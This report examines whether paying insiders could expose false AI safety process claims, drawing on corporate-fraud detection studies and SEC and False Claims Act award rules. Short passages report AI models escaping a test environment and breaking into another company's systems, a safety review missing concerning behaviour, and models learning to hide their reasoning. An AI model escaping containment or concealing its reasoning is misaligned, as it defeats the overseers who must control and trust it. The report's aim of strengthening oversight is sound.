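# Whistleblower Rewards and False AI Safety Claims

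## Why are an AI developer's claims about its own safety procedures hard for outsiders to check?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They typically publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. With a new model, they also typically publish a system card, which reports the tests the company ran on it. Customers, investors and governments use these documents to judge how careful a company is, but they often have no way to confirm that the company did what it describes. The people who can confirm it are insiders, meaning current or former employees and contractors who know from their work what the company did. Some researchers have proposed paying insiders to report false safety claims, much as the US government already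 pays people who report securities fraud.

### Process claims and output claims

An output claim is about how a model behaves, for example that it refuses nearly all requests for help with making a nerve agent. A process claim is about what the company did, such as which tests it ran, which safeguards it applied, and whether it followed its own rules. An outsider with access to the model can check the claim about nerve agents by sending the same requests again, though the results may differ a little if the company has since changed the model or its filters. Outsiders can't check a process claim this way, because if a company skipped a test last March but says it ran it, running the test today would only show how the model behaves now.

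*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors rerun portions of a developer's computing work to confirm that a training run matched its description, and concludes that this would probably work if the right tools existed. Even then, rerunning computations would not reveal human decisions, such as a manager's decision to shorten a test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or a company. Outside testers have mostly done evaluation. They typically query a version of the model through an API, an interface for requests from other software, and do not see the company's live internal systems (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Published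 documents fill little of the gap, since they rarely give the precise conditions of a test or allow a reader to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result (Brundage and colleagues). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and counts safety practices and pre-deployment testing among the subjects on which the public lacks information.

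Outsiders' access has begun to improve. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days inside OpenAI after the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, but the investigators could not query the model involved. According to Charnock and colleagues, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

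How much an outsider can conclude depends on what the company shares. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material from Anthropic, and METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Ruling out deception is harder than judging an argument. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. They say only the highest can rule out deception, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

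### Four claims and the records behind them

Anthropic has published much detail about its procedures, including accounts of its own mistakes, so its documents are a convenient place to look for claims about them that are specific enough to be true or false.

Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview that it arranged a 24-hour alignment review "before deploying an early version of the model for widespread internal use". An alignment review looks for signs that a model will act against its developer's intentions. Internal use began on February 24. To check the claim, an investigator would want the timestamps on the test runs and the access logs showing when staff outside the small testing group could first use that version. Security and infrastructure engineers would normally hold the access logs. The alignment, interpretability and security staff who ran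 roughly a dozen sets of tests have the results, and research leadership reviewed their joint recommendation before lifting the block on widespread internal use. Proving that the review took place as described would not show that it worked. Anthropic itself reports that the review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in later monitored use.

The same document also claims that the evaluations come "from the final snapshot of the model" unless the text says otherwise. A snapshot is a saved version, and a model can change considerably from one to the next. Checking the claim requires the snapshot identifier in each evaluation's log, which the evaluators keep. An outsider who tests the finished model and gets similar scores learns that the published scores are plausible, but not which snapshot produced them.

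In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says that it "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A developer that rewards or penalises this text risks teaching the model to hide what it is doing. Checking Anthropic's claim requires the code that scores the model during training, and the inputs to that code, for every training environment. Training engineers hold this evidence, probably in pieces spread over several teams.

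Three days after publishing a risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. The test plan and the testers' report would show which description of the test's scope is right, but the team that did the work holds both. A reader outside the company had little chance of noticing the difference.

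### Why a skipped safeguard is hard to see

Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is a standard example, since a driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes credence attributes, which outsiders can identify only by repeated observation or at great cost, from "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot identify without inside information. It treats bias in an AI system as a credence attribute, because an organised third party could collect enough cases to measure it. The amount of testing a system went through is a Potemkin attribute. The difficulty of checking hurts honest sellers as well as buyers. Brundage and colleagues point out that a responsible developer pays for its precautions, while a less cautious competitor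 can make similar claims for less.

With most products, accidents eventually expose sellers who cut corners. Accidents are less likely to expose frontier AI developers, because the dangers they test for are severe but rare. Suppose skipping a certain evaluation leads to visible harm one time in 200. A company that skipped it for ten models in a row would still have about a 95% chance of causing no visible harm. Its managers might come to believe the evaluation was unnecessary, and no victim, journalist or accident investigator would have a reason to ask about it.

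Something close to this has happened, though by mistake. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had run models without the safeguards it required against biological misuse. The Next Web reported the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged a concern that similar gaps could exist elsewhere, according to a summary on the investment site Webull. With no known harm to alert anybody, the public found out because the company chose to disclose the gap. The Next Web adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, can demand an outside audit of such reports but had not done so.

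### The four-week evaluation

A fictional developer states in its safety framework that every model above a certain capability threshold passes a four-week dangerous-capability evaluation before internal use. Such an evaluation tests whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The company then puts a model above the threshold into internal use after three days of testing. Two months later, it repeats the four-week claim in the model's system card. Nine people know that the testing stopped early, and no harm follows.

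Developers do not generally publish who can open which internal records, so any account of what those nine people see is partly inference. Knowledge may spread further than an outsider would guess. When Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) appeared with passages blacked out, the company had made the full text available to its internal review team, to its technical employees more broadly and to METR. For the fictional developer, a plausible division is this:

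| Staff | What they normally see | What they can show in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators (three people) | Test plans, run logs, raw results | The tests stopped on the third day, and most of the plan never ran |
| Training engineers (two) | Saved versions of the model, training code and data | When the model was ready, and which version the evaluators received |
| Security staff (one) | Access permissions and usage logs | The hour at which other employees could first use the model |
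| Policy staff (one) | Drafts of the framework and the system card | Who approved the four-week sentence, and whether anyone objected |
| Executives (two) | Summaries, schedules, sign-offs | Who allowed early use, and for what reason |

A run log becomes evidence of a false claim only when someone compares it with the published claim, and in most companies different people work with the two. An evaluator may never have read the safety framework closely, and a policy manager who knows the claim by heart may never have opened a run log. Executives have the fullest picture, but they also have the most to lose from reporting it.

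### False statements, broken promises, aspirations and errors

The four-week sentence in the fictional system card is false. It describes a practice that the company had already departed from for that model, and people who approved the text knew this. If the company had only written, before the model existed, that it would test all future models for four weeks, then testing this one for three days would have broken a promise rather than made the statement false. A broken promise is a lie only if the company never meant to keep it. The commitments to host independent evaluators are promises of this type. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company is "unilaterally committing" to them. If the evaluators never arrived, that alone would not mean his statement was false when he made it.

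Much of the language in safety frameworks is too vague to be false. Anthropic says that outside parties will conduct evaluations "as appropriate", Google DeepMind uses the same phrase, and OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible" (all three are quoted by Charnock and colleagues). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework whose developer "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications "as necessities dictate". Probably no record could disprove any of these statements, because the developer decides what is appropriate or necessary. A company that fears exposure can protect itself by writing more of its framework this way, which limits what any informant could achieve.

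Honest errors are common too, and some are large. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical fault exposed Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes. The same fault had already affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without anyone noticing. (Anthropic's claim quoted above was about neither of these two models, so the fault does not show that claim to be false.) The author guesses that many groups were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. Reading a hundred random samples would probably have caught the problem. If the guess is right, no insider knew about the fault for a long time, so no reward could have produced a report during that time. Anthropic (2026) also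 corrected a smaller error in June 2026, in a system card that described a grading change the company had not yet applied to the published results.

From outside, an error and a lie look much the same: a wrong sentence, followed perhaps by a correction. The difference lies in what people at the company knew when they published it, and the evidence for that is in messages, meeting notes and memories. In the example, a message in which an evaluator asks for the remaining twenty-five days and an executive refuses would go a long way towards settling the matter. (A court would want to know further whether the statement was material, meaning important enough to affect the decision of the investor, customer or agency to whom the company made it.)

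### Paying for the information

A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A whistleblower reward is money for such a report, usually a share of what the wrongdoer has to pay. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) suggests that informants about AI companies could receive 10–30% of the resulting sanction, the range used by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices statements made to investors. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, also treats rewards and stronger protection for employees as a large step towards making enforcement feasible. In the four-week example, no accident will prompt an investigation and a test of the model's outputs would find nothing, but any of the nine could point an agency to the right log and date.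 A reward gives them a reason to do so even if no one has been harmed. However, the reward depends on a penalty, and it is far from obvious that any authority would fine a company for testing a model for three days when it had claimed four weeks.

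## Who actually uncovers corporate fraud?

The case for paying insiders assumes that employees are a good source of information about corporate wrongdoing and that many of them now keep quiet. Too few cases of false AI safety claims are known to test these assumptions directly. Corporate fraud provides much more evidence, because lawsuits and press coverage record how hundreds of frauds became public.

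### Tracing 216 frauds to their source

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to establish who first exposed each large corporate fraud in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 securities class actions, which are suits that shareholders bring together against a company for misleading them. They kept the suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, then dropped those that judges had dismissed, those that settled for less than $3 million, and those about wrongdoing by outside parties. They also removed 14 cases in which the company could not have known that its optimistic statements would turn out wrong. That left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. These are alleged frauds, since the companies settled before a verdict and almost never admitted wrongdoing. They accept that some cases may have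 involved gross negligence or mistakes instead of fraud.

For each case they read about 800 news articles, looking for whoever set the disclosure in motion. The press sometimes called someone else the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became famous as the Enron whistleblower, but they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which had raised the alarm earlier. They credited journalists only when an article did not attribute its information to somebody else. A law student and at least one author coded every case independently, and the authors coded all the cases again a year later.

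Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have good reason to hide their role in exposing fraud. The researchers therefore credited them with the discovery if bets against a company had been unusually high in the three months before the disclosure. This rule moved 17 cases into the short-seller group. To check their disclosure dates, the researchers looked at share prices, which fell by an average of about 20% in the two days around the disclosures they had picked.

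In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the fraud, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The authors set these cases aside, and the remaining 152 divide as follows:

| Who brought the fraud to light | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by settlements and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
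| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

These numbers come from Dyck and colleagues' September 2009 manuscript, which preceded publication in the *Journal of Finance*. In a 2007 working paper, they gave somewhat higher shares for employees (19%), industry regulators (16%) and the media (14%).

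Employees are the largest group in the table, but they exposed only about one in six of the frauds it lists, and 12% of all 216. Their true share is probably higher. An employee who secretly tips off a reporter may be counted under "media", as the paper acknowledges, and when an employee persuades management to stop a fraud early, there is no lawsuit to count.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). Tips exposed 43% of the cases, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55% of the tips came from employees. Employee tips therefore exposed about 24% of cases (55% of 43%), which is not far from the figure for large US companies, although the separate percentages sound much more favourable to employees. ACFE's *Occupational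 Fraud 2024* (2024) gave similar shares, with tips exposing 43% of cases and employees providing 52% of the tips.

However, the 43% figure is weak evidence about how often tips would expose false process claims, because the two sets of cases differ a great deal. ACFE surveys its members about frauds they investigated, which leaves out any fraud that no company asked an examiner to look into. Some 90% of the cases involved an employee stealing or misusing the organisation's resources, only 6% involved false financial statements, and the median loss was $104,000. A company that is losing money to a dishonest purchasing manager wants its staff to speak up and may run a hotline, whereas a company that benefits from a false statement about its own testing has an interest in their silence.

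### What employees gain and lose by reporting

Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied the effect of financial rewards by comparing health care with other industries. Under the False Claims Act, a private person who sues a company for defrauding the US government (a qui tam suit) can keep 15–30% of what the government recovers. The government pays for a large part of American health care, so employees in that industry have a better chance of such a reward than most employees elsewhere. They found that employees revealed 7 of the 17 health-care frauds (41%), compared with 19 of 135 (14%) in all other industries. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005). They conclude that a strong financial incentive brings forward people with information.

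Employees in health care might also report more fraud because the industry is heavily regulated and its staff are more alert to harm, but across the sample, employees in regulated industries were no more likely than others to be the source. Another possible explanation is that flatter organisations let more employees see what executives are doing. Employees did reveal fewer frauds in industries with taller hierarchies, but the health-care gap remained after allowing for this. A health-care fraud was 27 to 37 percentage points more likely than a fraud in another industry to have an employee as its source, depending on which of these factors the analysis included.

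Rewards might also attract baseless accusations. The paper tests this by comparing the share of shareholder suits in each industry that its filters removed as frivolous. It reports 37% for health care and 58% elsewhere, though its own counts imply 43% for health care. The test is indirect because it counts suits by shareholders rather than reports by employees.

The health-care result is suggestive, but it rests on seven cases. Crediting two of them to somebody else would have lowered the employee share from 41% to 29%. Comparing shares also can't show whether rewards led employees to reveal frauds that nobody else would have found, or to reveal sooner what a regulator or journalist was about to find anyway. Both would raise the employee share, but only the first would mean that more frauds came to light. To separate them, researchers have to study how reporting and enforcement change when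 the rewards do.

In a February 2010 summary of their article, Dyck and colleagues nevertheless proposed extending qui tam payments to corporate fraud in general, arguing that employees otherwise tend to lose by reporting. Among their cases, three qui tam suits that had already settled paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waits of up to ten years. By contrast, Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, could not bring such a suit and tried to make money from what he knew in other ways. He bet against the company's shares until he realised that this was insider trading. He then approached a short seller, who paid him nothing, and a newspaper, which refused to pay. A lawyer for shareholders gave him a small consulting contract.

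The harms to whistleblowers were more predictable. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. The whistleblower stayed anonymous in 37% of the employee cases, which suggests that many expected a report to damage their reputation rather than improve it.

Legal protection made no visible difference, at least at first. In July 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required listed companies to set up confidential channels for complaints about accounting, and strengthened protection against dismissal. The employee share of detections then fell from 18% to 13%, while the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%. Employees revealed five of the 38 cases in the later period, too few to draw much from the fall. The study also suggests why protection might not be enough. A secure job does not make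 up for being shunned by colleagues or passed over for promotion, and job protection does not help if the company collapses.

Beri and Baker's case studies, which inform their proposal for an AI whistleblower office, give more detail on the people involved. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries; 23% concern fraud and 20% concern safety violations. The researchers spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields, including the whistleblower's motives. Where the evidence was unclear, they give a range whose lower end counts every unclear case as a "no".

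At least 90% of these whistleblowers were insiders, and about four-fifths of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. This is consistent with the much lower figure in the table above because the two studies had different starting points. Beri and Baker started with known whistleblowers and counted how many worked for the organisation, while Dyck and colleagues started with frauds and identified who exposed them. Only the second method can show how often employees are the source.

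At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, usually mixed with others. At least a third held a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. The low figure for money is hard to interpret because only four whistleblowers used a legal channel that could have paid them. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and between 40% and 83% doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. Half first reported inside their own organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside it.

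As Beri and Baker say, their sample favours famous cases in which the report succeeded. It leaves out people whose reports led nowhere and people who knew but said nothing. The second omission matters most for rewards because, if people with strong moral reasons will report without payment, rewards are needed to persuade colleagues who saw the same thing and kept quiet. Beri and Baker gathered some information about these colleagues but found it too sparse and imprecise to publish. With only 30 cases, small differences between the percentages are also unreliable.

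### Frauds that nobody reports

All the figures so far cover only frauds that somebody exposed. If employees are good at exposing frauds that are easy to find anyway, but poor at exposing well-hidden ones, the figures will make employees look more useful than they are. The figures could also understate their usefulness. Judging this would require knowing how much fraud stays hidden.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how common fraud is by comparing how often it came to light at former clients of Arthur Andersen and at companies with other auditors. Andersen was one of the largest American accounting firms until the Enron scandal destroyed its reputation in late 2001. It had audited about a fifth of all large listed companies, and these companies suddenly had to find new auditors, who had every reason to check the books carefully. Journalists and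 short sellers also searched Andersen's former clients for the next Enron. The paper counts only frauds that had begun before the scandal.

Suppose a share F of companies commits fraud. In ordinary times a share D of those frauds comes to light, and under the extra scrutiny a larger share S does. The rate of exposed fraud is then F × D among ordinary companies and F × S among Andersen's former clients. The first rate divided by the second is D/S. Since S cannot be more than 1, D/S is at least as large as D, so it is an upper limit on the share of frauds that normally comes to light. For instance, if fraud were exposed at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, at most a third of frauds would come to light in normal times.

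The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. If they were more prone, the method would overestimate the amount of hidden fraud. Earlier research found that Andersen's clients corrected their accounts no more often than comparable companies did.

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that about a third of corporate frauds come to light (0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45). They also estimate that 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The detection rate varies with the definition of fraud, from 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed to 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for misconduct that led the SEC to take formal action over a company's accounts. In an earlier draft, from August 2014, they estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven companies was involved.

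If the 216 known cases were between 33% and 47% of the total, there were roughly 460 to 650 frauds, and employees publicly exposed about 4–6% of them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales argued in their earlier article that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. If that is right, when employees know about a fraud, usually none of them exposes it. This is the best argument in these data for trying rewards, although it doesn't show that money would change the outcome.

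### How far accounting fraud resembles a false safety claim

Outsiders can detect false accounts because reported profits should eventually turn into cash, and a company has to file figures that analysts can compare with those of competitors. Analysts, auditors, short sellers and the SEC all work largely from such material, and together they exposed 69 of the 152 frauds in the table. A false statement about how long a test lasted need not affect any figure in the accounts. If these four groups had found nothing and everyone else had found the same cases, employees would have exposed 31% of the detected frauds instead of 17%, but 69 frauds would have stayed hidden. So employees may well be more important for exposing false process claims than for exposing fraud, but a smaller proportion of those claims may come to light.

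However, much of what Dyck, Morse and Zingales call fraud was not false accounting. In roughly four cases out of ten, the company did not have to correct its accounts. The pharmacy chain CVS allegedly promoted its expansion without disclosing that a shortage of pharmacists was forcing it to scale back. Ascend Communications allegedly announced that it would ship a faster modem before its competitor did, despite strong signs, including from the supplier, that this was impossible. Like a false claim about testing, these statements misdescribed what was going on inside the company. Employees also revealed frauds of this kind, and 38% of the frauds they revealed involved no correction of the accounts.

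One of those employees, George Galatis, was in a situation close to an AI evaluator's. He was an engineer at Northeast Utilities who came across misconduct by managers while trying to maintain safety standards. Employees typically learn about fraud this way, through their ordinary work, according to the paper. The three evaluators in the four-week example would too. Short sellers, by contrast, have to search for it. Galatis later said that he would not blow the whistle again.

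Even the frauds outside accounting tended to leave clues elsewhere. In the Ascend case, which a newspaper columnist exposed, outsiders could check whether a modem had shipped on time. The auction house Sotheby's had concealed a price-fixing arrangement with its rival Christie's, which a long Justice Department investigation uncovered. An AI safety evaluation that ended after three days has no supplier, delivery date or participating rival to provide such clues.

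Journalists might partly make up for this. The media exposed 13% of the frauds, or nearly a quarter when cases are weighted by settlements and fines. Journalists who broke such stories went on to better careers than comparable colleagues. Frontier developers are famous enough to attract such attention, but a reporter would most likely still need a source inside the company to learn that a test had ended early.

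AI employees may not be as willing to report as employees who find false accounts. In about 35% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower seems to have wanted to avoid legal liability for taking part in the fraud. A finance executive who signs false accounts knows they can go to prison. An evaluator whose employer overstates the length of a test may see no legal risk in staying silent, may not be sure that the statement was illegal, and may even think the shorter test was enough. Fraud statistics probably overstate how readily an evaluator would come forward without some other reason to do so.

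## How do the SEC programme and the False Claims Act pay insiders?

Money could give an evaluator a reason to come forward, and US law offers it in two main ways. Under the SEC's whistleblower programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an insider gives the agency information and receives a share of the penalty if the agency uses it to win a case. Under the False Claims Act, an insider, called the relator, can sue on the government's behalf in a qui tam suit. The maximum share is 30% in both. The main difference is who can bring the case. Only the SEC can bring an SEC enforcement action based on a tip, so the informant gets nothing if the agency doesn't act. A relator can continue a qui tam suit alone if the government declines to take part.

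### From a tip to an SEC award

The insider first sends the SEC a form describing the suspected violation, and the agency's staff decide whether to investigate. Insiders can withhold their names if a lawyer files for them, but they must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them. The SEC also blacks out identifying details, usually including the company's name, in the award orders it publishes. This protects informants, but it also means outsiders often can't tell which enforcement actions began with a tip.

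To be paid by the SEC, an insider must voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

Information counts as voluntary only if the person provides it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask them about the subject. Suppose an investigator phones one of the three evaluators who know that the fictional developer's four-week test ended after three days. If the evaluator has not already told an authority, their answers will earn no award, however useful they are. Original information must come from the person's own knowledge or analysis, so forwarding a newspaper article does not qualify. The SEC also does not pay if its enforcement staff never received the information or did not use it in the case. A sanction of $900,000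 earns the informant nothing, while one of $1.1 million can earn them up to $330,000.

The information must also go to the SEC itself. In May 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington heard the case of an anonymous informant who claimed an award without having taken his information directly to the SEC. *Whistleblower Says SEC Rule Shift Cost Him Bounty* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the judges appeared split. Until the courts settle the point, an insider who speaks only to a journalist or another agency risks losing the award.

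Under the SEC's Rule 21F-4, employees can give their company a chance to correct a problem without losing their priority over later informants. If they report internally and then go to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats the information as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report. An evaluator who told the compliance department on 1 March could tell the SEC as late as 29 June and still rank ahead of a colleague who went straight to the agency in April. If the company investigated the complaint and then reported the violation to the SEC, the evaluator would also get credit for what the company disclosed. Many potential informants could benefit from this rule, since the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied often reported internally first.

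The same rule limits awards for senior and compliance staff. Officers and directors normally cannot claim for wrongdoing they learned of from another employee's complaint or through the company's compliance procedures. Similar limits apply to people whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, and to outside accountants who discover a violation during an audit that securities law requires. Without these limits, the people who run a company's internal controls could profit by bypassing them.

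There are three exceptions. These people can claim if they reasonably believe that the SEC needs the information to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also claim 120 days after raising the matter with the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or their supervisor. In the four-week example, an executive who learned of the short test only from an evaluator's complaint would probably need one of these exceptions. The evaluators, who saw the test stop, probably would not, unless the SEC regarded safety testing as a compliance function.

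When a case ends with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed has 90 days to apply for an award. Staff make a preliminary recommendation, which the applicant can contest, and the commissioners issue the final order. The SEC pays awards from a separate Investor Protection Fund, which it finances with sanctions collected from people who broke securities law. The fund held about $319 million at the end of September 2025.

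A successful applicant may have to wait for payment, because the award is a share of what the SEC collects, not what it orders the company to pay. In one 2025 case, the SEC credited an informant with identifying key witnesses and documents and saving its staff significant time. It paid the informant nothing with the final order because it had not yet collected any money.

### How the SEC sets the percentage

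By law, the awards in a case must total between 10% and 30% of the money collected, however many informants share them. If all three evaluators reported together, they would divide one award.

Under a rule in force since December 2020, the SEC presumes that an informant should receive the maximum award of 30% if this is unlikely to exceed $5 million, meaning that the SEC expects to collect no more than about $16.7 million. The presumption does not apply to people who took part in the wrongdoing, unreasonably delayed reporting it or interfered with their company's internal reporting system. The SEC can also set it aside if the informant gave only limited help, or if a maximum award would harm the public interest.

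The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which runs a similar programme for commodities and derivatives markets, has adopted much the same presumption, effective 16 October 2026. It estimates that about 82% of its successful claims could qualify, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026). The CFTC hopes to spend less time working out percentages in small cases. Informants would also find it easier to predict what a report might earn them.

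When setting larger awards, the SEC considers the significance of the information, which it describes as a critical factor, and how much the informant helped afterwards, for instance by explaining complicated transactions or pointing staff to witnesses. The share can rise if the violation is still harming investors, or if it took place partly abroad and would be hard to investigate without an insider. It can also rise if the informant took part in the company's internal reporting system, although nobody has to report internally. The SEC cannot lower the percentage just because the award would be very large.

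In fiscal 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the informant had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. It reduced none for interference with internal reporting. Delay and complicity could each reduce awards for a fair number of potential informants. In Beri and Baker's sample, between 20% and 33% of whistleblowers were complicit in the wrongdoing they exposed. At least 67% first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, so up to a third may have taken longer. An employee who waits for management to correct a false statement may therefore receive a smaller award.

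### What the SEC has paid since 2024

SEC awards have swung widely over the past three fiscal years, which run from October to September.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips received (approximate) | 25,000 | 27,000 | 26,000 |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 | 65 |
| Total awards | $255 million | $60 million | $158 million |
| SEC enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Money the SEC obtained in orders | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion | $1.1 billion |

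The award figures for 2024 come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The award figures for 2026 and the enforcement figures for all three years come from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

The number of tips is a poor measure of how many insiders come forward. Two people sent in about 14,000 of the tips in 2024 and 12,000 in 2025. Excluding their tips, the total was about 11,000 in 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, and about 15,000 in 2025. Only 11% of the 2025 tips concerned corporate disclosures and financial statements, the category that best fits a company's false statement to its investors. Market manipulation and fraudulent offerings accounted for more than half. Sorting the tips may also be getting harder, since lawyers for whistleblowers told Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower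 Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, that artificial intelligence is producing a surge of them.

Very few tips lead to an award. Even excluding the two bulk senders, the SEC received roughly 300 tips in 2025 for each person it paid that year, although the awards were mostly for information from earlier years. Most people who applied for an award after a completed case were also unsuccessful, with the SEC granting awards to 48 people in 2025 and denying them to 275. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* calculates that about 16% of final orders granted an award, compared with 35% in 2024. Many of the failed claims were probably weak, because applying takes little effort and some people apply repeatedly. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three frivolous claims, and it barred five people in 2025.

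Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of the next fiscal year. Awards recovered later in the year. In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to a person whose tip had led to an investigation of misleading disclosures to investors, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026). That one award made up almost a third of the year's total.

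Lawyers who represent whistleblowers disagree about what the recent figures mean. Smoak (2026) argues in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that the SEC has become stingier with awards but still strongly supports the programme. The Legal 500 article on the rebound urges insiders to come forward now. Law firms earn fees from successful claims, so their encouragement deserves some caution.

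The fall in enforcement is more worrying, because today's penalties pay for future awards. If every dollar the SEC obtained in 2026 had come from a case that began with a tip, and if it collected all of the money and paid the top share, informants would receive about $330 million, compared with about $2.5 billion for 2024. The actual 2026 figure will be far lower. For now, older cases may keep awards up. Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026) estimates probable pending awards at between $218 million and $654 million, but also reports that the SEC's headcount fell by 17% in fiscal 2025.

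The SEC has also turned away from cases against listed companies, the defendants that matter most here. Less than 7% of its stand-alone actions in 2026 were against listed companies or their subsidiaries, the lowest share since at least 2013, according to figures from the consultancy Cornerstone Research cited in Legal 500's enforcement review. The SEC brought 235 stand-alone actions that year, so at most 16 were against these companies. An insider at a large company deciding whether to send a tip has to consider how likely the SEC is to act on it, as well as the percentage it would pay.

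### Suing on the government's behalf

Congress passed the False Claims Act to stop contractors cheating the Union Army with poor supplies or supplies that never arrived. Private citizens who sued could keep half of the recovery. In 1943, after complaints of abuse, Congress cut back relators' powers and ended their guaranteed share, and qui tam suits almost disappeared. They returned after Congress restored the incentives in 1986, following a series of defence scandals that included a $640 toilet seat. Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority* recounts this history, which suggests that the size of the reward, and the relator's right to it, strongly affect whether people sue. (Congress changed other parts of the law at the same time, so money was not necessarily the only cause.)

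The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to make one. Acting knowingly includes recklessly ignoring the truth. The false statement must be connected to a payment, so misleading the public or investors is not enough on its own. For example, the Act could apply to a supplier that falsely told an agency it had done tests required by the contract, then sent the bill.

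The relator, almost always with a lawyer, files a complaint in a federal court and gives the Justice Department a copy, along with a written account of the evidence. The court keeps the complaint secret for 60 days so that the government can investigate before the company knows about the suit. The court can extend this period if the government has good reason, and in complicated cases the extensions can last for years.

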